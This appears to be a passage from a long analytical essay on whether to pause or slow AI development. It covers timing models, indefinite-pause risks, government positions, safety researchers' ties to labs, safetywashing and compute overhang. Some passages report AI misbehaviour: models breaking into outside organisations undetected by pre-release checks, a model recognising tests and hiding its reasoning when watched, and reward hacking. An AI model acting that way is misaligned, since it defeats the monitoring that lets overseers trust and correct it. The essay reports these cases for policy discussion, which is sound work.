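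If gamma is 2 or 3, the 10 per cent risk that the median researcher gave in AI Impacts' latest survey is too high to accept even for infinite wealth, but acceptable if AI would double lifespans. On these assumptions, the economic case against delay depends on AI's predicted medical benefits. It would be much weaker if narrow models, which Dan Hendrycks would exempt from his pause, could produce most of the cures.

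Jones's model also leaves out the main purpose of a pause, which is to give safety research time to lower the risk. It compares using AI with not using it, though Jones says that waiting may be best if such research succeeds. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include waiting. After the code was corrected in August 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

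### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, who also wrote *Superintelligence*, compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never doing so. The average person has about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

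(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Just below the 97 per cent limit, each person would almost certainly die at once but would have a small chance of living for many centuries. Average remaining lifespan would still increase, but few people would choose the gamble. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he gives later years of life less value, the best launch date is somewhat later.

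Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by a fifth each year, his formula puts the best time to launch after about seven years, when the risk has fallen to about 10 per cent. Another year of work would then lower it by about two percentage points, while ordinary causes would kill about 2.5 per cent of people. If safety work cut the risk by only a hundredth each year, the best choice under the formula would be to launch immediately at any risk below about 69 per cent, since waiting would achieve so little. The case against delay is therefore strongest when safety research is nearly useless. Many supporters of a halt also believe that it is nearly useless, but they disagree with Bostrom about whether a very dangerous launch is better than none.

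Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest in the weeks and months after developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In many versions of his model, the best course is to pause at that stage for a few months or a few years, and in some it is also best to hurry to reach it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument is thus against pausing early, but it supports something close to Scott Alexander's surgical pause. He adds that the models do not by themselves justify any particular policy.

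Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, then 58, writes that he finds such arguments for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom counted the interests of all future generations and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this conclusion treats living people as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation delayed for so long would be just as valuable. Someone can accept both objections and still give future people enough weight to justify waiting a decade.

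Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that launching AGI at a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish decision-makers would accept a higher risk. An elderly executive, for example, might gain from a launch that was a bad bet for everyone else.

### A pause that does not end

All these calculations assume that someone can end a delay at the right moment. Barnett (2023) doubted this in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He put the chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10 and 50 per cent.

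He described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause. Germany suspended nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 for what was meant to be three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor. Or governments could write rules strict enough to amount to a ban. American companies may legally build nuclear power stations, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

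Barnett thought an AI pause would be especially hard to end. If developers had to prove that a system was not hiding its intentions, they might fail for decades. An overhang would also build up during the pause. Officials who feared a sudden jump in capability would then have a reason to extend the pause, which would make the overhang larger.

A long pause would also be hard to maintain. Barnett compared it to abolishing tax havens, which survive because each one profits from refusing to cooperate. A country that built advanced AI while the others waited could gain far more. Maintaining the pause would also get harder every year. The price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years, so even a ban that made hardware ten times more expensive might lose its effect within a decade. Better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for some vision tasks about every nine months.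 If that continued for ten years, developers would need about one ten-thousandth as much.

To stop this, governments would have to police small experiments and the publication of ideas. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government with the powers of a police state, and that the habits people learned under it might outlast the pause. He would accept even such a government if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed that one was.

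One of several objections in the comments on Barnett's essay was that governments would give up the pause long before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. The objection is still strong, because the two halves of Barnett's argument are in tension. If a pause is so hard to maintain, it will most likely collapse, and he has less reason to fear that it will last for ever. The two dangers could both occur only if governments were unusually determined.

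Another participant in the debate said hardly anyone there wanted a complete stop. He wanted to restrict dangerous systems while allowing safe ones, much as the ban on testing nuclear weapons left room for nuclear power. He also thought it foolish to forgo a "stop button" just because it might never be needed, since governments might be unable to build one later.

The historical record does not show how long a pause on AI would last. Barnett himself listed moratoria that ended fairly soon, including the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 American pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists had workable safety rules for recombinant DNA within about a year. A pause on AI might end as quickly if researchers could agree on comparable rules.

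Barnett was sympathetic to some regulation, including requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and requiring licences for powerful systems, neither of which would stop research.

### Concentrated power and open models

A less extreme version of Barnett's fear is that if only approved developers may train powerful models, those developers and the officials who approve them would gain power over everyone else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose such restrictions partly for this reason.

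The dispute is sharpest over open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In August 2026 he urged the United States to lower the barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. Even a moderate pacing rule could severely restrict them. A company can monitor the use of a model it runs on its own computers and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore probably forbid open releases first.

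Bostrom is more worried about governments. A pause that exempted national security would move AI work from companies to armies, where the public sees less of it. He thinks this could encourage destructive uses and make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI's help. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium avoids the problem by exempting nobody, but governments would find it much harder to accept.

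Supporters of a slowdown can reply that power is already concentrating without one. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and if recursive self-improvement works, the first to achieve it might leave the others behind. Open models would help spread that power only if rivals could keep up and people could control what they downloaded. If a system is dangerous because nobody can control it, giving everyone a copy increases the danger. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit regulators' powers and refuse military exemptions, but a weaker reason to let a handful of companies set the pace of development.

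### The White House and its allies in September

The American government's refusal to slow down rests mainly on national advantage. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. But Johnson was more conciliatory than Trump and wanted to meet industry leaders to agree on safeguards.

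Trump also opposed a slowdown because he expected data centres to be "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and to enrich the states that hosted them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. He conceded that "we have to be careful" but did not think this justified stopping an industry. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei's essay appeared, Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen, according to Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

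The argument from national advantage holds only if the winner of the race can control what it builds. If an American company builds a system that nobody can control, being first will not protect the United States. Trump avoids this difficulty by denying that AI could take over, so his case depends more on his view of the risk than his talk of China suggests.

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, distrusted the companies' motives. He thought Amodei's plan resembled "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep out new rivals. If the companies' unreleased models were frightening, he wrote, they should slow down on their own and "stop pretending" they needed anyone else's permission. He also pointed out that they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

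Sacks accused the leading AI companies of seeking rules that would protect them, while Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. These accusations are incompatible, since rules that would ruin the companies cannot also be a scheme to protect them. Sacks has a better point when he says that companies can slow down on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training without waiting for their rivals, though only by weeks.

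Zuckerberg also preferred to let each company decide whether to slow down. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Huang went furthest, telling CBS News that he wanted AI developed "as fast as we can" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. A few weeks earlier he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two statements are compatible, because a company can lose control of its tests without endangering humanity, but no one could know that the risk is exactly zero. His estimate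 also doesn't cover the years after 2030.

Huang compared AI to the airline industry, where safety is essential but passengers need not be afraid. He attributed the summer's incidents to companies that were still learning to make products rather than run experiments. Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* that he thinks existing laws are enough until someone finds a clear gap in them. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that he also suspected people who warned of doom of having "ulterior reasons". Huang has his own interest in the dispute, because a pause on large training runs would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

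### The refusal since September

Huang softened his position slightly in October. Asked whether he would stop supplying chips to irresponsible developers, he said he would, after talking to them first, but that Nvidia has limited means of judging what its customers do. In the same interview, quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia strives to stop supplying chips to customers building unsafe AI*, he argued for faster progress, saying that AI is the best tool for monitoring AI. This is a reason to speed up work on monitoring, but it doesn't show that every other capability should advance at the same speed.

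Trump also softened his language, though he still refused to slow down. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News. He promised to resist anything that would "control and stifle" it. Later that day he told NBC that he and Xi Jinping both saw some minimal safeguards as a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reported.

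Trump's government was more willing to slow China down. Days before the summit, it moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

At home, the administration has begun to treat attacks by AI agents as a practical problem. In October its Super Intelligence Force warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. In November its officials tried encouragement instead, asking government agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months in the hope that more companies would report them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Testing models before release is still voluntary.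 None of these measures would delay a training run, but Democrats are due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, and IBTimes UK expects them to press for tougher oversight.

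## Whether safety researchers should work with AI developers or oppose them

People who think AI could cause human extinction have a reason to keep their distance from AI companies, yet many of them work for those companies, and some founded them.

### Why safety advocates joined the companies

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), Scott Alexander compared the AI field to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early safety advocate who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders launched it with a warning about the damage AI could do. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more careful. According to Alexander, most of a $580 million investment in Anthropic came from effective altruists and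 members of the related rationality community.

Readers often asked him why people who feared AI weren't fighting AI companies. He answered that public shaming would mostly hurt the companies capable of shame and give the lead to others that cared less. He asked whether people would rather have superintelligence built by OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He invented the dates, and conceded that a 30-year delay might change the answer because alignment research could advance enormously in that time.

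Alexander also thought the alliance was useful. The companies funded safety teams that did good work, gave those teams the latest models to study, and were willing to discuss common rules on publishing dangerous results. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and he feared that a campaign against their employers would make them see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

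Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, responded to these arguments four months later in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She objected to the idea that asking for slower progress would betray AI researchers. They presumably don't want to destroy the world either, she argued, and many of them think AI might. If safety advocates keep quiet because companies could retaliate, she wrote, they should call that fear of punishment, not cooperation. She also asked who "we" were in these discussions. Even if researchers inside the companies have to stay on friendly terms, in her view, millions of other people don't, and they can campaign for a slowdown.

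### When a race is worth joining

Alexander's choice between OpenAI and Facebook assumes that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so careful developers should build it first. Grace used simple game-theory models to test that assumption.

Grace starts with an ordinary arms race. Two players, A and B, each have 10 units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50 per cent chance that both players lose everything if either builds. The table shows what A can expect to gain or lose.

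| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −10 |
| A builds | −1 | −6 |

If A builds alone, A loses one unit and then has an equal chance of winning 10 or losing 10. A should therefore wait if B waits and build if B builds. More generally, let *p* be the chance of destruction. A's expected payoff from building alone is 9 − 20*p*, which is better than waiting only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If B is building, A's expected payoff is −1 − 10*p* from building and −10 from waiting, so A should build unless *p* is above 90 per cent.

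Grace made up the payoffs, and a realistic payoff for extinction would push the 45 per cent threshold much lower. The game still shows that a rival's existence is not enough to justify a race, since both players might be willing to wait if they could talk. In the game, a second builder adds no danger. Anthropic's critics reject that assumption, because they think each new competitor makes the others hurry.

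In a more detailed model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between safety and capability. In one example, the rival spends nothing on safety, unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and half of the careful player's safety work also protects the rival. The careful player has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it ignores safety and no chance if it works only on safety. Working only on safety is still its best choice, because a rival that wins with half the safety work it needs is less dangerous than a careful player that wins with none. Grace doesn't put much trust in the model, but the result depends heavily on how much of one company's safety work its rivals adopt, which Anthropic's strategy is meant to increase.

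### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its strategy of competing at the frontier so that rivals copy its safety practices a "race to the top". Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks the company is doing that anyway. He wrote in his resignation post that people at Anthropic are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly (quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*).

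The strategy depends on a chain of four causes and effects.

1. Building frontier models lets a company do safety research that applies to the most dangerous systems.
2. Its good practices attract staff and customers.
3. Rivals copy those practices so as not to lose staff and customers.
4. Regulators turn the practices into rules for everyone.

The first link is plausible, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models. Even *What just happened?*, a hostile essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, praises Anthropic's early attempts to read the inner workings of neural networks. But access to frontier models has not solved the main problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, wrote in September that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Outside researchers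 can study frontier models if a company gives them access, so safety research needs that access more than it needs another company building the models.

Amodei's evidence for the second link is mostly his experience of recruiting. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the companies become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect on customers only "sometimes", and gives no figures for either. Some individual cases support him. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2024 after resigning over safety, as The Verge reported in *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*.

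Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, attracted by Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026), but he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. A reputation for safety can thus attract people who speed up development as well as people who make it safer. Dylan Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction, leaving Anthropic's safety staff in early 2026 to become head of preparedness at OpenAI, according to VKTR.

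The evidence for the third link is better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy by May 2024, when other companies promised at Seoul to write their own. When Anthropic offered to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI matched the offer within days. But governments deserve some of the credit for the policies. Britain had asked the leading companies to publish their safety plans before the Bletchley summit, so the companies might have written some kind of policy without Anthropic's example.

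Companies can also copy the form of a policy and leave out what made it useful. A commenter on *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework* thought the third version of Google's policy was worse than the second because Google described the section on alignment as merely "exploratory" and "illustrative". The commenter also considered all the companies' policies too weak or too opaque for small changes to matter. Competition has also lowered standards. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Ten months later competition from rivals led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause, although the strategy was for the company with the best practices to raise the others' standards.

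Regulators have adopted some of the companies' practices. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like those several already had, and Amodei says the White House accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. But lawmakers have mostly adopted the least demanding practices, such as publishing documents. No American law requires a company to stop training at a dangerous threshold, as Anthropic's policy once did. Voluntary policies may also have given legislators an excuse to wait.

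Amodei admits that although the strategy works best for the leading company, a leading company also speeds up everyone else. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Even *What just happened?* credits Anthropic with one example, not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But this delayed public chatbots only until OpenAI was ready, and Claude went on sale a few months later.

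### Safety research that made better products

The opponents' strongest historical evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers use those comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that the second model gives its answers high scores.

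Alignment researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models as a step towards supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to judge. It also made language models much easier to use. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. According to *What just happened?*, ChatGPT grew out of that work and out of WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Some alignment researchers had joined the WebGPT project because they were told that a model that could look things up would be more honest.

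Researchers concerned with safety helped advance language models at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously. He helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020, then led work on a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the scaling work that produced GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. The essayist finds it striking that Amodei now presents racing at Anthropic as the answer to a race he helped start.

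Christiano has defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

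*What just happened?* replies that researchers used overhangs to excuse speeding up almost anything. Some defended faster progress in algorithms because a shortage of chips would limit AI later, and others made similar arguments for more investment or better training methods. If safety researchers find a reason to accelerate every ingredient, nothing will be left to slow AI down later. The essay adds that many people in the field now expect AI to improve itself through better software alone. In that case, a shortage of chips would not have protected anyone.

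The critics are right that alignment researchers helped build the products that started the commercial boom. It is less clear how much this sped up AI development. Companies unconcerned about extinction risk had good commercial reasons to make chatbots obedient, and they might have developed RLHF themselves within months, or only after several years. RLHF also provided some safety benefit by making models better at refusing dangerous requests.

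### Safetywashing

Critics use the term "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined whether safety tests leave room for this. They gave many language models a range of ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They then checked whether models with high scores also did well on tests that researchers use to measure safety.

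More capable models scored higher on many of the safety tests. For example, a popular test of truthfulness asks questions that people often answer with a common misconception. A model that knows more will avoid more of these mistakes even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. A company could therefore train a larger model and announce that it had become safer. Scores on other measures had little to do with capability, including one that compares how confident a model is with how often it is right.

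The study shows how companies could mislead people, but not how often they intend to. The correlation also doesn't make a safety test worthless, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is an improvement however it came about. But a researcher who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should prefer problems that won't be solved just by making models larger, because her work will matter less where the company would have made the same progress anyway.

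Even sincere researchers can find it hard to separate safety work from capability work. Anthropic's first paper said that researchers should "tackle alignment directly" by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. No such assistant existed, so they had to build one, and it was the predecessor of Claude. Today Anthropic is trying to automate alignment research. *What just happened?* predicts that this will speed up recursive self-improvement, because a model that can plan and run safety experiments can plan and run other AI experiments too. Supporters would answer that if companies are going to automate capability research anyway, it would be worse to leave safety research unautomated. Their answer is reasonable, provided that the safety research doesn't hasten the automation of capability research, which it is meant to keep up with.

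### Money and silence

Working for a company also gives a researcher something to lose. Employees of frontier developers often own shares whose value depends on the company's growth, and they need their managers' goodwill to get computing power. In *What just happened?*, a researcher admits that he joined OpenAI partly for the prestige. He once downvoted a post criticising the alignment community's closeness to AI companies, apparently because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also found no public criticism that Christiano made of OpenAI while working there, and thinks this silence led others to trust the company's plans more than they should have.

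OpenAI tried to keep employees silent even after they left. In 2024 it emerged that the company required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the press reported on it.

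Supporters of working with developers can reply that insiders do speak publicly about the risk. Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and more than a thousand employees have signed the letter asking for the means to slow down. These are good counterexamples, but both statements were fairly safe to make. Amodei signed the letter himself, and Hubinger added that he considered the risk from present models low. An employee publicly asking Anthropic to cancel its next model would be a better test of whether insiders can speak freely.

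### The resignations

OpenAI lost several of its best-known safety researchers in 2024, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team working on the alignment of superintelligence and left in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power but never delivered it, according to the headline of a report by Kahn listed under Gwern's *‘AI safety’ tag*. That weakens Alexander's argument that companies support their safety teams generously, though it is evidence about only one company.

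Fortune (2026) noted that the public criticism had fallen mainly on OpenAI until that year. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a letter to his colleagues. Coxon, who had spent three years at the two companies, followed on 8 September. He wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". PBS reported his complaint that they cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

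Coxon told interviewers that the companies' leaders wanted to develop AI safely and that the problem was competition. He worried about self-improving systems, which he thought could arrive as early as 2027, but did not think today's models were likely to take over. He hoped American companies would agree to slow down together, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

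Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, but he did not join Coxon in resigning. Fortune and the Hindustan Times both described Hubinger as a current Anthropic employee.

Coxon's post about his resignation had more than 90 million views within a day, according to TIME figures quoted by Exame. He left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, so nobody could accuse him of trying to raise their value. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives fuelled it further. Amodei published his own call four days after Coxon's post, and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people, so it is hard to know how much attention the resignation would have attracted by itself.

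Later that autumn David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned too. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he admitted that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". He thought the companies needed a different culture as well as new rules. According to Mowshowitz, Robinson was not especially worried about extinction. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the same week as Robinson's resignation.

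### Between joining and opposing

A researcher who doesn't want to work for a developer or campaign against one can, for example, join a government institute. Such an institute can test models without profiting from their sale, and ministers may listen to it, as Britain's prime minister did in November. But its staff depend on companies for access to models, and politicians set their priorities.

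Independent evaluators such as METR can reach the public directly, as METR did with its report on the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators embedded in a company should see more than other outsiders, but a company that invites them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. They may therefore hesitate to publish anything that would end their access.

Academics are freer than researchers at AI developers to criticise any company and to choose problems with no commercial value. They can do a great deal of research with models that anyone may download. But they usually lack the money to train a frontier model and the access to examine one before its release, so they may learn about a new danger late.

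Some safety researchers at AI developers have a formal duty to find fault with their employer's work. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger described how a revised Responsible Scaling Policy had given his team a role in internal reviews. Decision-makers therefore hear the team's criticism, though they can overrule it.

Safety researchers who work for AI developers can turn to whistleblowing as a last resort. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and for a promise not to punish people who went public after other channels failed.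 California's SB 53 has since given legal protection to some employees who report catastrophic risks.

### Evidence about what one person changes

A researcher deciding whether to take a job needs to estimate her counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if she takes it and what happens if she doesn't. If the company would otherwise hire someone almost as good, she adds only the difference between them. The same is true of any harm she does. A pretraining researcher whom the company could replace within a month speeds up AI very little, but one who discovers a method two years before anyone else would have may speed it up a great deal.

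The best evidence on the value of safety jobs at AI developers would be a record of decisions that safety staff changed. A company could list each time they asked it to delay a release, add a test or stop a training run, and how it responded. If managers usually agreed only when the request had no downside for the company, the case for joining would be much weaker. Evidence of what happens when safety staff leave would also help. The 2024 departures from OpenAI offer a natural experiment, but the company's models and competitors were changing at the same time, so a decline in its safety practices would have several possible explanations.

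Testing Amodei's "race to the top" argument requires evidence about whole companies. Internal documents might show whether OpenAI or Google released a model early because of Anthropic, and whether they adopted a safety practice because job candidates had asked about it. Without such evidence, neither Amodei nor his critics can show whether Anthropic has reduced or increased the overall risk.

Leaving can also have an effect, but a researcher can usually resign from a company only once. Coxon's warning carried weight partly because he had helped to build the models. A researcher might therefore join a company planning to resign later, but this works only if she does little to advance dangerous capabilities in the meantime and is still willing to leave when the time comes.

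On present evidence, the case for working inside an AI company is strongest for people who test models, look for hidden goals or review the company's decisions, because they can use their access without making the product much more capable. It is weakest for people who build frontier models at a company they consider more careful than its rivals, because they contribute directly to the race and it is uncertain whether their employer's example does enough good to make up for that.

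*What just happened?* objects to researchers making this decision by calculating their individual effects. It compares them to investors who buy into a bubble because they plan to sell before it bursts. Each investor treats the others' behaviour as fixed, and together they make the bubble bigger. The essayist suspects that the people who launched ChatGPT thought someone else would do it if they didn't, even though the most likely competitors included other alignment researchers who thought the same. He advises people to choose as if they were deciding for many others in their position.

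He also wants them to state in advance which beliefs their decision depends on, and to admit when those beliefs prove false. For example, someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because it had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready could have written down that reason. When the company weakened the promise in February 2026, she would have had to either find another reason to stay or leave.

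## Whether extra time would make AI safer

Most proposals to pause or slow AI assume that safety researchers would make good use of the extra time. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in 2023, thought they would make less progress during one than if development continued.

### Belrose's argument about feedback

Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment researchers have to work by trial and error, as engineers do, because complicated things rarely work at the first attempt. A pause, she said, would have forced researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers had already aligned so well that there was little left to improve.

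She also thought alignment and capability research were almost inseparable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, had made language models both safer and more useful. If most alignment advances are like this, a law that stops capability research will stop much alignment research too.

Belrose cited as historical evidence the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran small experiments. MIRI, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose expected a real pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

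Research before 2020 is an imperfect guide to what a pause would achieve, because researchers then had no capable models, and during a pause they would still have the existing ones. MIRI may have failed because theory is a poor way to study alignment, or because the problem is as hard as MIRI says, in which case experiments on language models could also fail.

Belrose was optimistic about alignment partly because developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She expected training to remove any secret hostile plan, since such a plan would not help a model earn good ratings. But training removes only what it penalises. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations in 2026, the company wrote in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment so severe. It was still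 trying to find and remove training tasks that encouraged such behaviour.

### Why the answer may have changed since 2023

Amodei also thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks an extra year or two could be used for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), more testing, and "operational excellence", which roughly means running an AI company without careless mistakes.

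Someone who agrees with Belrose could repeat her argument today, since the models of 2028 will presumably teach researchers more than those of 2026. But stronger models are becoming harder to study. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. Anthropic has found that as models advance, it gets harder to monitor them and to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

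Researchers can learn about deception from today's models while they can still catch some of it, which weakens the case for always waiting for the next model. In principle, they might have more to learn from a model that recognised every test, but learning anything from its behaviour would be much harder.

### How large an overhang a pause creates

Belrose's other main argument was that if governments paused the training of larger models but not the development of chips, an overhang of unused computing power would build up. She noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause, and developers could use the whole improvement immediately if governments lifted the pause all at once.

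Better algorithms and growing investment can produce a larger overhang in less time. Suppose that the hardware available for the biggest training run grows 2.5-fold a year, because companies buy better chips and more of them. Suppose also that algorithms improve 3-fold a year, so that developers can get the same result with a third of the computing power. Together these give

2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold growth a year

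and over two years

7.5 × 7.5 ≈ 56-fold growth.

A two-year pause on training alone would let developers jump about 56-fold in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. This figure assumes illustrative growth rates, which a pause might well change.

| What happens during the two years | Hardware growth per year | Algorithm growth per year | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
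| Only large training runs stop | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 56-fold |
| Spending on hardware also stops growing | 1.32-fold | 3-fold | 16-fold |
| Governments also stop the production of AI chips | None | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Algorithms also improve at half their usual pace | None | 1.73-fold | 3-fold |

The second row keeps only Belrose's rate of improvement in what a dollar buys. Investors might well spend less if companies couldn't train larger models, but companies would still want chips to run their existing models. The last row allows for researchers finding fewer improvements when they cannot test them at full scale.

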